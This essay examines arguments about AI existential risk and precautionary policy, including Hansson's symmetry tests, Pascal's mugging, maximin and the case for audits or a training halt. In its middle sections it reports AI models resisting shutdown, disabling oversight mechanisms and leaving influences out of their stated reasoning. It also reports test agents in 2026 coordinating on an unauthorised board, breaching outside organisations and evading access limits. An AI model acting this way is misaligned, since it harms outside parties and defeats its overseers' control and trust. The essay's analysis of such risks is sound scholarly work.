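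Even the ice research may not be strong enough to act on. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) discuss an influential projection of rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. They propose that planners act on such a claim only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence sufficient, because planners who accept a new result too early may make the wrong preparations and later have to change them.

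### Two premises and four ways out

Cappelen and colleagues examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Both premises are about what will happen, so the conclusion is a prediction. To show only that this could happen, an advocate needs just one possible future in which extremely powerful systems exist and destroy humanity. But it is not enough for each part to be possible separately. A tossed coin could land heads or tails, but not both. Likewise, if nobody could build extremely powerful AI without first learning to control it, then extremely powerful AI and uncontrolled AI would each be possible, but extremely powerful, uncontrolled AI would not be.

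The paper sorts the ways in which the argument can fail into four "survival stories", each of which has its own difficulty:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful. The difficulty is that AI has improved quickly, attracts a great deal of talent and money, and may soon help to improve itself.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, although each country and company wants the benefits and fears losing the race.
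- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. Against this, resources are scarce and humans plan to keep AI under control, so its goals are likely to conflict with ours.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. The more powerful the systems are, the more reliable the safeguards have to be, and there are limits to how reliable anyone can make them.

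Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. The advocate therefore has to describe a future in which research continues and succeeds, and the resulting systems have dangerous goals and escape detection. However, a sceptic who says that catastrophe is impossible has to show that at least one of the stories cannot fail. Cappelen and colleagues rightly stress how hard this is, since nobody can guarantee that a ban will hold, or that safeguards nobody has designed yet will work. A sceptic who accepts the possibility but considers it remote has much less to prove, because they can think each story fairly likely without being sure of any. Cappelen and colleagues then turn the stories into rough estimates of p(doom), which is a separate task from showing that catastrophe is possible.

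Sceptics have most often defended the technical plateau story. They argue that making language models larger will not enable them to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on and that models learn badly from text written by other models. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter less over millennia than over the next few decades, and they are considering a period of a few thousand years. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a catastrophe can never happen, but it is of little use to an advocate of urgent action, because a danger that might take a thousand years to appear is no reason to legislate now.

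The argument also leaves its last step unexplained, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or some other means. They count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful human choice as failures to survive, but not the mere loss of political control. Their analysis helps locate the defences that might fail, but showing that catastrophe is a serious possibility also requires an account of what happens after they fail.

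Optimists can also accept survival stories on too little evidence. Betz describes a report by the campaign group WWF that presented a scenario of a fully renewable energy supply by 2050 and concluded that the goal was achievable. Such a scenario shows at most that the outcome is consistent with current knowledge, not that anyone can bring it about. Similarly, a coherent description of AI with safe goals does not show that anyone knows how to build it.

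### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The catastrophe in the two-premise argument seems to be a single event in which very powerful systems defeat humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken economies, political institutions and public trust. Eventually, an event that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

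Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Forged evidence and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these developments would end civilisation on its own. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how interconnected parts affect one another, to explain how they might do so together. A small disturbance spreads through a network, the effects reinforce each other, and at some threshold the system changes abruptly.

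An accumulative catastrophe is easier to connect with current events, since AI-made disinformation and automated surveillance already exist. A plateau well short of superintelligence would protect us from a machine takeover but perhaps not from an accumulative catastrophe, which requires less advanced AI. The argument is weak on the collapse itself. Kasirzadeh cites chain reactions in financial markets and electricity grids, which are good evidence that failures can spread. But markets and grids have usually recovered, so these cases do not show that the damage would be permanent. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. An advocate can point to current harms as evidence that the process has begun, but without a threshold nobody can tell whether those harms are bringing a collapse closer.

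### What a laboratory demonstration proves

Much of the evidence for the decisive hypothesis comes from tests in which researchers give an AI model an opportunity to misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reviews this research. It focuses on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper distinguishes a system's capability to do something from its propensity to do it without being told to. Lying on request demonstrates the capability to lie but is no evidence of the propensity.

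One experiment tested whether models report honestly what influenced them. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions from a standard test of knowledge, in some cases with a hint, such as the answer a person had supposedly given. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. With a hint, they frequently switched to the suggested answer, but they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The comparison with unhinted questions makes this good evidence that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. This matters for oversight because one way to catch a dangerous system is to read its reasoning. Such omissions do not establish that a model is hiding anything, though some researchers have read them as attempts to deceive. A model might also leave out the hint because its written reasoning is a poor record of how it reached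 the answer.

Other demonstrations look more alarming. In one, researchers set models a series of maths problems and asked them to shut themselves down midway. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another, researchers gave models a goal such as making public transport more efficient, told them that "nothing else matters", and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to protect the original goal. The shutdown test is better evidence of propensity, because the models acted against their instructions. In the transport test, the models arguably did what they had been told, in a way that their instructions encouraged. Neither test shows that a model could defeat a competent operator who was trying to stop it.

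Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on AI scheming repeats the errors of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many scientists concluded that apes were acquiring language. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that in Nim's longest "sentence", which was sixteen signs long, he repeatedly begged for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theories and language that attributes human thoughts to models without justification.

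They accept several reasons why scheming is possible in principle: developers often specify goals badly, training data contain many human schemes that a model could copy, and AI agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them. These reasons describe how scheming could arise, and they would hold even if every demonstration so far were flawed.

How much the criticism matters depends on what a demonstration is meant to prove. A single well-documented run in which a model disables its shutdown command is enough to show that such a model can do so, even without a control group. But it doesn't prove the researchers' explanation of the behaviour. Similarly, when Washoe signed "water bird", she showed that she could produce those two signs one after the other, not that she could form a sentence. Claims that the model acted from a hidden goal, or that models often disable their shutdown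 commands, need the controls and careful counting that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026 several tests had consequences outside the laboratory. The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, were being tested on their hacking skills.

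METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own *Brief independent investigation* in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

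Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had incidents, which went back to April and happened in tests the company had set up wrongly. Malicious software from one of its models ran on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

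Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from these cases because they do not know how many similar tests passed without trouble. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates from a simulation by the AI Security Institute. An early version of OpenAI's model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the figures do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

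The incidents bear on some steps of a scenario in which humanity loses control of AI, but not on others:

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents act outside their authorisation | Has happened, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| They break into outside organisations | Has happened, at Hugging Face and three others |
| Many agents take part together | Has happened, with about 700 in July |
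| The developer does not notice in time | Has happened; OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack |
| Agents pursue harmful goals beyond a single task | Not shown |
| Agents defeat a determined effort to stop them | Not shown |
| Agents become powerful enough to overcome human defences in general | Not shown |
| Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future | Not shown |

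The July attack is strong evidence against the claim that developers can already oversee their agents reliably, since the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. It is weaker evidence about agents' goals. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were focused on getting a high score, which is the familiar problem of a system that pursues the measure of success instead of what its developers intended. But METR's explanation is an interpretation of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues advise treating with care. The setting also matters, because agents told to hack are more likely to attack the wrong target than agents doing ordinary work such as booking flights.

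OpenAI also remained able to stop its own work. It paused part of its training in August, and in September Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A catastrophe would require systems that a developer could no longer stop. To show that such systems are a serious possibility, an advocate still has to rely on the arguments about alignment and oversight that were available before July.

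## Testing an argument that rests on possibility alone

Even if everyone accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe, that possibility alone would be of little help in deciding what to do, because any measure they chose could also lead to a catastrophe. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed two tests for arguments that rest on possibility alone in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005).

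### Why possibility cannot select an action

Hansson wrote about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. Enthusiasts hoped it would cure cancer, and critics feared self-replicating machines that would replace humanity. Nobody knew whether such devices could be built, so nobody could assign meaningful probabilities to these outcomes. Each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

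Hansson calls a possibilistic argument a "mere possibility argument". In the negative version, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so A should not happen. The positive version has the same form, except that B should happen, so A should happen too.

Anyone can construct an unlimited number of arguments that rest on possibility alone. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could almost any failure to act. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that any new medical treatment could have lethal side effects that nobody predicted, and any new device could turn out to be useful to terrorists. If the possibility of disaster were enough to rule out an action, it would rule out every action and every alternative to it.

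People who argue from possibility are therefore prone to consider only the possibilities that somebody has raised, or to select the ones that suit a view they already hold. Hansson thinks the selection is most likely to be biased when rich or passionate groups have mobilised on only one side. In AI policy both sides are well organised, so a legislator will probably hear possibilities that point in both directions, though each speaker will mention only those that support their own side.

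None of this makes every such argument bad. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten fallacies common in public debates on risk, and the mere possibility argument is not among them.

### The two symmetry tests

Both are symmetry tests, which check whether equally plausible possibilities speak against the proposed action or for quite different ones. Hansson's "test of alternative effects" looks for an opposite effect of the same action. Applied to a negative argument, it has these steps, in which B′ is some other outcome:

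1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.
4. However, if A happens, B′ is no less plausible than B.
5. It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.
6. So A should happen.

The "test of alternative causes" asks whether something as bad could happen without A. It keeps the first three steps and changes the rest:

4. However, B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A.
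5. It is at least as urgent to prevent B′ as to prevent B.
6. So A should happen.

In the second test, B′ may be B itself. Hansson adds two qualifications. If the two outcomes are equally urgent, the last step is too strong, and the test only cancels the original argument without establishing the opposite. And "no less plausible" includes cases in which we cannot tell which possibility is more plausible. An advocate therefore fails a test if nobody can rank the possibilities, so the advocate has to find a reason for ranking them.

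One of Hansson's examples concerns flying robots the size of insects. Someone might oppose them because armies could use them to attack. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and if reliable intelligence makes war less likely, the robots might prevent one. The opponent can reply that terrorists could use them too, and a defender can answer that the robots could find terrorists in hiding. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute. He values the test because it forces both sides to examine their assumptions.

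An argument for a law has the positive form, with the law as A and the prevention of a catastrophe as B. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the law could also cause something at least as urgent to avoid as the catastrophe. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether something as good could come about at least as plausibly without the law. Hansson uses the second test against the claim that we should develop nanotechnology because it could make desalination cheap. Biotechnology or something else might do so instead, so until someone credibly outlines the solution, the hope of cheap fresh water is a reason to support technology in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

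### Independent audits

A law might require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument from possibility for such a law is that an outside auditor could find a dangerous flaw the developer had missed, and so prevent a catastrophe.

Audits could also cause a catastrophe. An auditor with access to a model might leak it or let someone steal it, and a favourable report might reassure a developer and a regulator who would otherwise have kept looking for flaws. Either could end as badly as the flaw the audit was meant to find, so whether audits pass the test depends on how plausible these outcomes are. The risk of a leak or theft is not a very convincing objection, because the developer's own staff already have access and auditors can work on its premises. False reassurance is more serious, since it requires only a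 poor audit that people trust. But a law can reduce that danger, for instance by making auditors publish what they did not test. Audits probably pass the test if the law is well drafted.

Advocates of mandatory audits have more difficulty with the test of alternative causes. Developers already test their own models, and an employee may raise the alarm. If these are at least as likely as an audit to catch a flaw, the possibility that an audit would catch it is no reason to require one. OpenAI was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. This helps the case for audits by showing that a developer's own checks can miss something important, though an auditor might have missed it too. "Audits could prevent a catastrophe" is also about as vague as the hope of cheap desalination. A requirement that auditors check whether agents can break out of a test environment is specific enough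 to compare with what developers already do.

### A halt to frontier training

A halt would ban training models more capable than today's. The argument from possibility is that a halt could prevent human extinction, that we should prevent extinction, and that we should therefore halt.

Opponents claim a halt could make extinction more likely. The critics of AI forecasting who compared the danger with an alien invasion go further and think restrictions would probably raise the risk. This might happen in at least two ways. Talent and money could move to less careful countries or companies, or to secret military projects, and the first extremely powerful system could then come from someone who has made little effort to control it. The world could also lose defensive uses of AI, since better models might find weaknesses in software before attackers do, or help to design vaccines against an engineered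 virus. Both sides fear the same outcome, so avoiding it is equally urgent for both, and all that remains is to compare how plausible it is that a halt would cause extinction with how plausible it is that continued development would.

Supporters of a halt have answers to both claims. Scher and colleagues want an international treaty with monitoring so that development cannot move elsewhere. If they are right that nobody knows how to give advanced AI human values, a careful developer may be little safer than a careless one. A halt to training also need not stop people from using existing models for defence, and it would deny better models to attackers as well as defenders.

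These answers work much better for some halts than for others. If one country halts alone, its rivals have the motive and the means to continue, and nothing in the measure stops them. Displacement then seems at least as plausible as prevention, so the test defeats the argument from possibility. An advocate of a national halt would have to argue about likelihoods, or claim that the halt would persuade other countries to do the same. Under an international halt, displacement is less plausible because it requires someone to evade the monitoring. How much less depends on how well inspections work, and no government has yet tried them on AI. A treaty also creates new possibilities, such as a war that begins when one power accuses another of cheating.

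The test of alternative causes is whether humanity could avoid extinction at least as plausibly without a halt. Developers might learn to control powerful models by studying the ones they build, or AI might stop improving for technical reasons. Defenders reply that competition leaves too little time to learn, and that a halt would provide it. Their opponents answer that researchers learn most from the most capable models, so extra time without new ones is less useful. This disagreement is partly factual, and research on existing models could narrow it. If safety researchers still have plenty to discover in today's models, the defenders' argument is stronger.

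A halt has a precedent in biology. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, biologists voluntarily deferred some of this work while they studied its dangers. A conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. Hansson thinks later evidence has confirmed the decision to resume, but he warns that precautions can outlast their reasons. In the 1980s, many countries responded to HIV by banning men who have sex with men from donating blood for life, and they kept the ban after better blood tests had made it unnecessary. The biologists' pause lasted seven months and needed the agreement of a single research community. A halt to frontier AI training would have to bind competing companies and states, probably for much longer, so its advocates need to explain how it would end.

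If the possibilities on both sides cancel out, only one argument against continuing to train has failed. Continuing could also end in catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that the opponents of a halt are right.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The obvious way to break such a tie is to compare the expected value of each option, which is found by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Brian Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, favours this method because rules that place a heavy burden of proof on one side can lead to extreme conclusions. He still thinks this method justifies a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. But expected values can also lead to extreme conclusions when a probability is tiny and the stakes are vast.

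The oldest example is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a rational person should bet on God's existence. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only finite pleasures if not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it hardly matters how unlikely God's existence is. The standard reply resembles Hansson's first test. There might be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a reward, and Pascal's argument gives no reason to consider this god less plausible than his own.

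Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging" creates a similar problem without infinite rewards. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will pay, it is rational by expected value to hand over his wallet once the offer is worth more than a trillion wallets. Anyone with a sufficiently extravagant story could rob him.

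An argument about AI can take the same form. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of eight lives, which few governments would treat as an emergency. If we also count ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the expected loss becomes ten million lives. The argument then depends almost entirely on the guess about future population, and a larger guess could outweigh any amount of doubt about the danger. An opponent of a halt to AI development can use the same population guess. A one-in-a-billion chance that a halt would leave humanity defenceless against some other cause of extinction is also an expected loss of ten million lives.

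### Ignoring probabilities below a floor

Some people propose ignoring any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. This would give Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger, and it resembles how regulators treat some risks as negligible.

The main objection is that the result depends on how finely we divide the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred thousand, ten times the floor. Someone could divide it into twenty scenarios, each with a different weapon or target and a chance of one in two million. Every scenario is then below the floor, so under the rule we would ignore them all, although the total danger is the same. A defender of floors can answer that we should first add up the chances of all the scenarios with the same outcome. But we then have to decide which outcomes count as the same, for example whether to group extinction with a permanent loss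 of human control.

Very small probability estimates are also often wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, cites an influential 1975 report that predicted one nuclear meltdown in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten, roughly thirteen times the predicted rate. That estimate was wrong even though engineers understood how reactors worked, so an estimate for AI that falls just below a floor would be a poor reason to ignore the danger. Hansson generally advises against decision rules that exclude whole types of information, as a fixed floor seems to do, because what we can safely disregard differs from one decision to another.

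### Why many advocates say they are not making a wager

Many advocates of urgent action think the problems with arguing from possibility alone hardly apply to them, because they believe the probability of catastrophe is substantial. Häggström, for example, bases his argument on a probability of about ten per cent, as do Scher and colleagues. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely, and nobody regards that as a case of Pascal's mugging.

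This is a good reply if the number is defensible, but it replaces the argument from possibility with a probabilistic one. Hansson describes the same move in an imaginary conversation about smoking. One person warns that cigarettes can kill, and the other answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The first then says that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely, which is a much stronger argument because scientists have studied smokers. Advocates who make this move about AI have to defend their estimate without comparable evidence. If they say under pressure that the figure is only a guess and that any possibility of extinction would be enough, they are still making the wager.

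A high p(doom) does not settle the matter either, because the case for a measure depends on how much it would change that probability. A treaty that lowered the chance of extinction from ten per cent to nine would reduce it by one percentage point, far too much for the comparison with Pascal to apply. But if a campaigner's own work lowers the chance by one part in a billion, the case for that work may again depend on vast stakes, even though the danger is not remote.

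### Mechanisms that break the symmetry

Advocates who do not want to defend a probability estimate need some other reason to take one possibility more seriously than its rivals. Hansson gives an example in which possibility is enough. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, yet he should clearly listen. Everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, pulling the trigger has no comparable chance of saving a life, and he loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body because they might prove toxic after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases, and that possibility is a reason to continue the research.

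The lack of a plausible mechanism can be a reason to dismiss a possibility. Studies have found no difference in autism between people who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and people who did not, and nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause autism, as activists say it might. Hansson concedes that nobody can prove with absolute certainty that it never does, but in the same sense riding a merry-go-round might cause autism, or the vaccine might protect against it.

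The argument about AI is stronger, because researchers can describe how a system might acquire goals its developers did not intend. Hansson suggests checking whether an argument applies equally to other technologies. Terrorists could use many technologies, but very few could pursue their own goals and resist correction. He also treats an uncertain danger as more serious if it is novel, is unlimited in space and time, or interferes with complex, balanced systems. An AI system that nobody could stop would meet at least the first two criteria.

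Even an argument that passes the tests is fairly weak. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz calls such arguments "weak and preliminary", because they consider only some of the possible effects of each option and a fuller analysis will replace them. He suggests they may be useful as steps towards a better argument.

Most of the mechanisms that advocates describe concern the danger, but the tests apply to the proposed measure. An account of how AI could escape control distinguishes AI from merry-go-rounds, but it does not explain why a halt would more plausibly prevent that escape than shift development to someone less careful. An advocate of a halt must also explain how it would reach less careful developers and what researchers would do with the time. An advocate of audits has less to explain, since a bad audit law is easier to correct than a halt that has given someone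 else the lead.

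## Applying a precautionary rule to AI

Advocates who cannot show that a catastrophe is probable often appeal to the precautionary principle. The rules that go by that name differ greatly in strength, so an advocate who cites the principle to support a halt to frontier training may be relying on a version that justifies only funding research.

### Three forms of the principle

The mildest form of the precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone "cost-effective measures" merely because the science is uncertain. This removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige a government to act, since it may still reject a measure that costs too much for what it achieves. Applied to AI, the principle supports study and most kinds of preparation, which cost little compared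 with the harm. It supports a restriction only if somebody can show that the restriction is cost-effective, which is difficult without some idea of how likely the harm is.

A stronger form of the rule imposes a duty to act despite uncertainty. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote such a version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under their version, when an activity raises threats of harm, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, but they did not specify which measures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rules out waiting to see what happens, but accepts that waiting can be part of a precautionary approach if officials keep monitoring and assessing the danger. A government could therefore satisfy this form of the rule by monitoring frontier developers closely, and an advocate of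 restriction would still have to explain why monitoring is not enough.

The Wingspread statement also contains the strongest form, in which the proponent of an activity must prove that it is safe. This form directly supports restriction, because the activity may not go ahead until the proponent meets the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this standard need not be absolute certainty, so the rule's effect depends largely on where legislators set it. The requirement also gives companies a reason to investigate risks that they might prefer not to know about if their products counted as safe until someone proved otherwise.

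The effect of a precautionary rule on frontier AI could depend heavily on what must be proved. Bengio argues that nobody yet has a way to demonstrably control even current general-purpose systems. If he is right, requiring proof that a model could never escape human control amounts to a ban for now, while requiring proof that it cannot break out of a particular test environment might only delay its release.

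### Maximin and a halt to training

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust p(doom) figures. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and the benefits forgone by halting frontier training count as a loss of 5.

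| | A halt would prevent a catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −5 | −5 | −105 |
| Continue | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Without the last column, the worst result of a halt is −5 and the worst result of continuing is −100, so maximin favours the halt, however unlikely the catastrophe is. But if a halt might fail, perhaps because a secret project builds the dangerous system anyway, its worst result becomes −105, since people suffer the catastrophe and have also gone without the benefits. Maximin then favours continuing. If the five-point difference is ignored because it hardly matters once everyone is dead, the two worst outcomes are equal and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

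The table has the same structure as an example from Hansson described in the Internet Encyclopedia. In the example, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would somewhat harm land animals that drink the water. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Other writers prefer a rule called minimax regret. The regret of an outcome is the difference between what we got and the best we could have got in the same situation, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the table, the largest regret from a halt is 5 and the largest from continuing is 95, so minimax regret recommends the halt. Two cautious rules can therefore recommend opposite things, so an advocate cannot simply say that decision theory recommends caution.

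### Checking Gardiner's conditions

Even when maximin gives a clear answer, that answer may be bad. Suppose that one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. But if the better result has a 99 per cent chance in each case, the first option has an expected value of only 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

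The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin only under certain conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

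Frontier AI probably meets the condition that probabilities cannot be reliably estimated, at least if the critics of AI forecasting are right. But an advocate who relies on this cannot also rely on a ten per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who trusts that figure enough to base a treaty on it should weight the harm by it and does not need maximin. People who trust only a wide range, such as one to twenty per cent, fall between these two cases.

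It is much less clear that there is little to gain above the guaranteed minimum. Bengio thinks AI could bring immense benefits if humanity solved the problems of control and coordination. He replies that it may be worth slowing down, even if we find the cure for cancer a bit later. That is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but the loss is not small for patients who will die in the meantime. A different defence, which the Internet Encyclopedia attributes to Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. But anyone who applied this consistently would have to refuse every benefit that came with any realistic chance of extinction.

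The rule also requires a guaranteed minimum. A national halt doesn't provide one, since other countries can carry on developing AI, and an international halt provides one only if inspections work.

Extinction is unacceptable, so continuing without restriction meets the third condition. But audits, licensing and every other measure that makes extinction less likely without ruling it out also meet it. Maximin compares only worst outcomes, not their probabilities, so it ranks a well-audited industry and an unaudited one equally if extinction is the worst outcome of both. Advocates of moderate measures should therefore avoid maximin, because it gives them no argument for those measures.

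Maximin was meant to avoid judgements of probability, but requiring outcomes to be realistic brings them back. In the table, the recommendation changed once we allowed that a halt might fail. An advocate of a halt has to count an AI takeover as realistic and a successful secret project as unrealistic, while an opponent has to do the reverse. Requiring a serious possibility doesn't settle the dispute, because people can describe a mechanism for both outcomes. To exclude either one, we have to judge it too implausible to matter, which is a rough judgement of probability. We can consistently make that judgement about far-fetched stories while admitting that we have no reliable probabilities for the rest, but most of the disputed AI scenarios are not far-fetched enough to exclude so easily.

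Gardiner's conditions raise a further problem even if they all hold. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that they describe an easy decision, in which a precaution that requires little sacrifice is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Almost any sensible rule would recommend that precaution, so we learn little about whether to take precautions that require a large sacrifice and might fail, such as a halt to AI training. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule or formula could capture precaution.

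### Sunstein's objection and Steel's answer

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulations create risks too. He does not object to weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

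Sunstein's argument works like Hansson's symmetry tests, but Sunstein takes his examples from actual regulation. One is a proposal to cut the arsenic limit for American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might, in the worst case, cause more than 100 deaths a year. Each year the new limit would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. Spending on that scale can itself cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Researchers disagree about the size of this effect, but at the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, one death for every $7 million, the new limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. It might also drive some people to private wells that contain more arsenic. A government that had to avoid every possible risk to life could therefore adopt neither limit.

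Sunstein thinks many people find that the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Films have made an AI takeover easy to picture, but it is harder to picture a vaccine that went undiscovered because of a halt. This is a fair warning to advocates of a halt, but the bias can also favour their opponents, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Sunstein also mentions unrealistic optimism as a reason why some risks get too little attention.

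He still thinks it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He suggests a narrower principle under which officials would give low-probability catastrophes careful attention and weigh the risks on all sides. For AI, officials would consider human extinction, even if it were unlikely, as well as the dangers of halting AI development. They would avoid paralysis because they could weigh one danger against another, but they would need some idea of how likely each one is.

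Steel tries to answer the objection without giving up a general principle. He rejects the popular proposal to require a fixed minimum of evidence before the principle applies, because the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may also reach that minimum, and the principle would then recommend both for and against the precaution. He instead proposes proportionality, which has two parts. "Consistency" requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. "Efficiency" requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that a version consistently recommends. To find a suitable version, Steel starts from a safety target and looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results.

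Suppose a precautionary rule aims to avoid human extinction, and its standard of evidence is that nobody can exclude the danger. A halt then fails the consistency requirement, because nobody can exclude that it would lead to extinction. A stricter standard would require a described mechanism, some steps of which have already happened. The argument that AI could escape human control arguably meets this standard, since AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. The argument that a national halt would shift development elsewhere may meet it as well, because frontier developers already work in more than one country. An international halt does better, but partly because no government has yet tried to inspect AI training, so there is no record of anyone evading inspectors. A standard based on past evidence may therefore unduly favour untried measures.

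Steel's efficiency requirement favors audits, which cost far less than a halt. A supporter of a halt can reply that the lower cost doesn't matter because audits would not meet the safety target. Steel's requirements don't settle that dispute, but under them the supporter has to show that the evidence for the halt's own dangers falls short of the standard used to justify restricting AI, and that no cheaper measure would meet the safety target.

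### Precaution as a procedure

*Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling 2016) argues that critics of the precautionary principle mistake it for a decision rule. Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, accepts that officials need more detailed methods to decide what to do, however the principle is worded. He sees it mainly as a process for examining a decision when the evidence is incomplete, and thinks officials should apply it equally to every option, including doing nothing. On this view, applying it to a new technology but not to the alternatives is a misuse that does not count against the principle itself.

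He lists practical features that such a process should have. The people assessing a technology should be independent of those with a stake in it. They should search deliberately for blind spots, compare several policies and possible substitutes, and question the claimed benefits as well as the risks. They should also look for proxies, or measurable signs of possible harm. For example, chemical regulators can ask whether a substance persists in the environment before anyone knows whether it is toxic.

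For AI, a proxy might be whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. To question the benefits, one might ask a developer why the promised medical research needs a more powerful model than those the developer already has.

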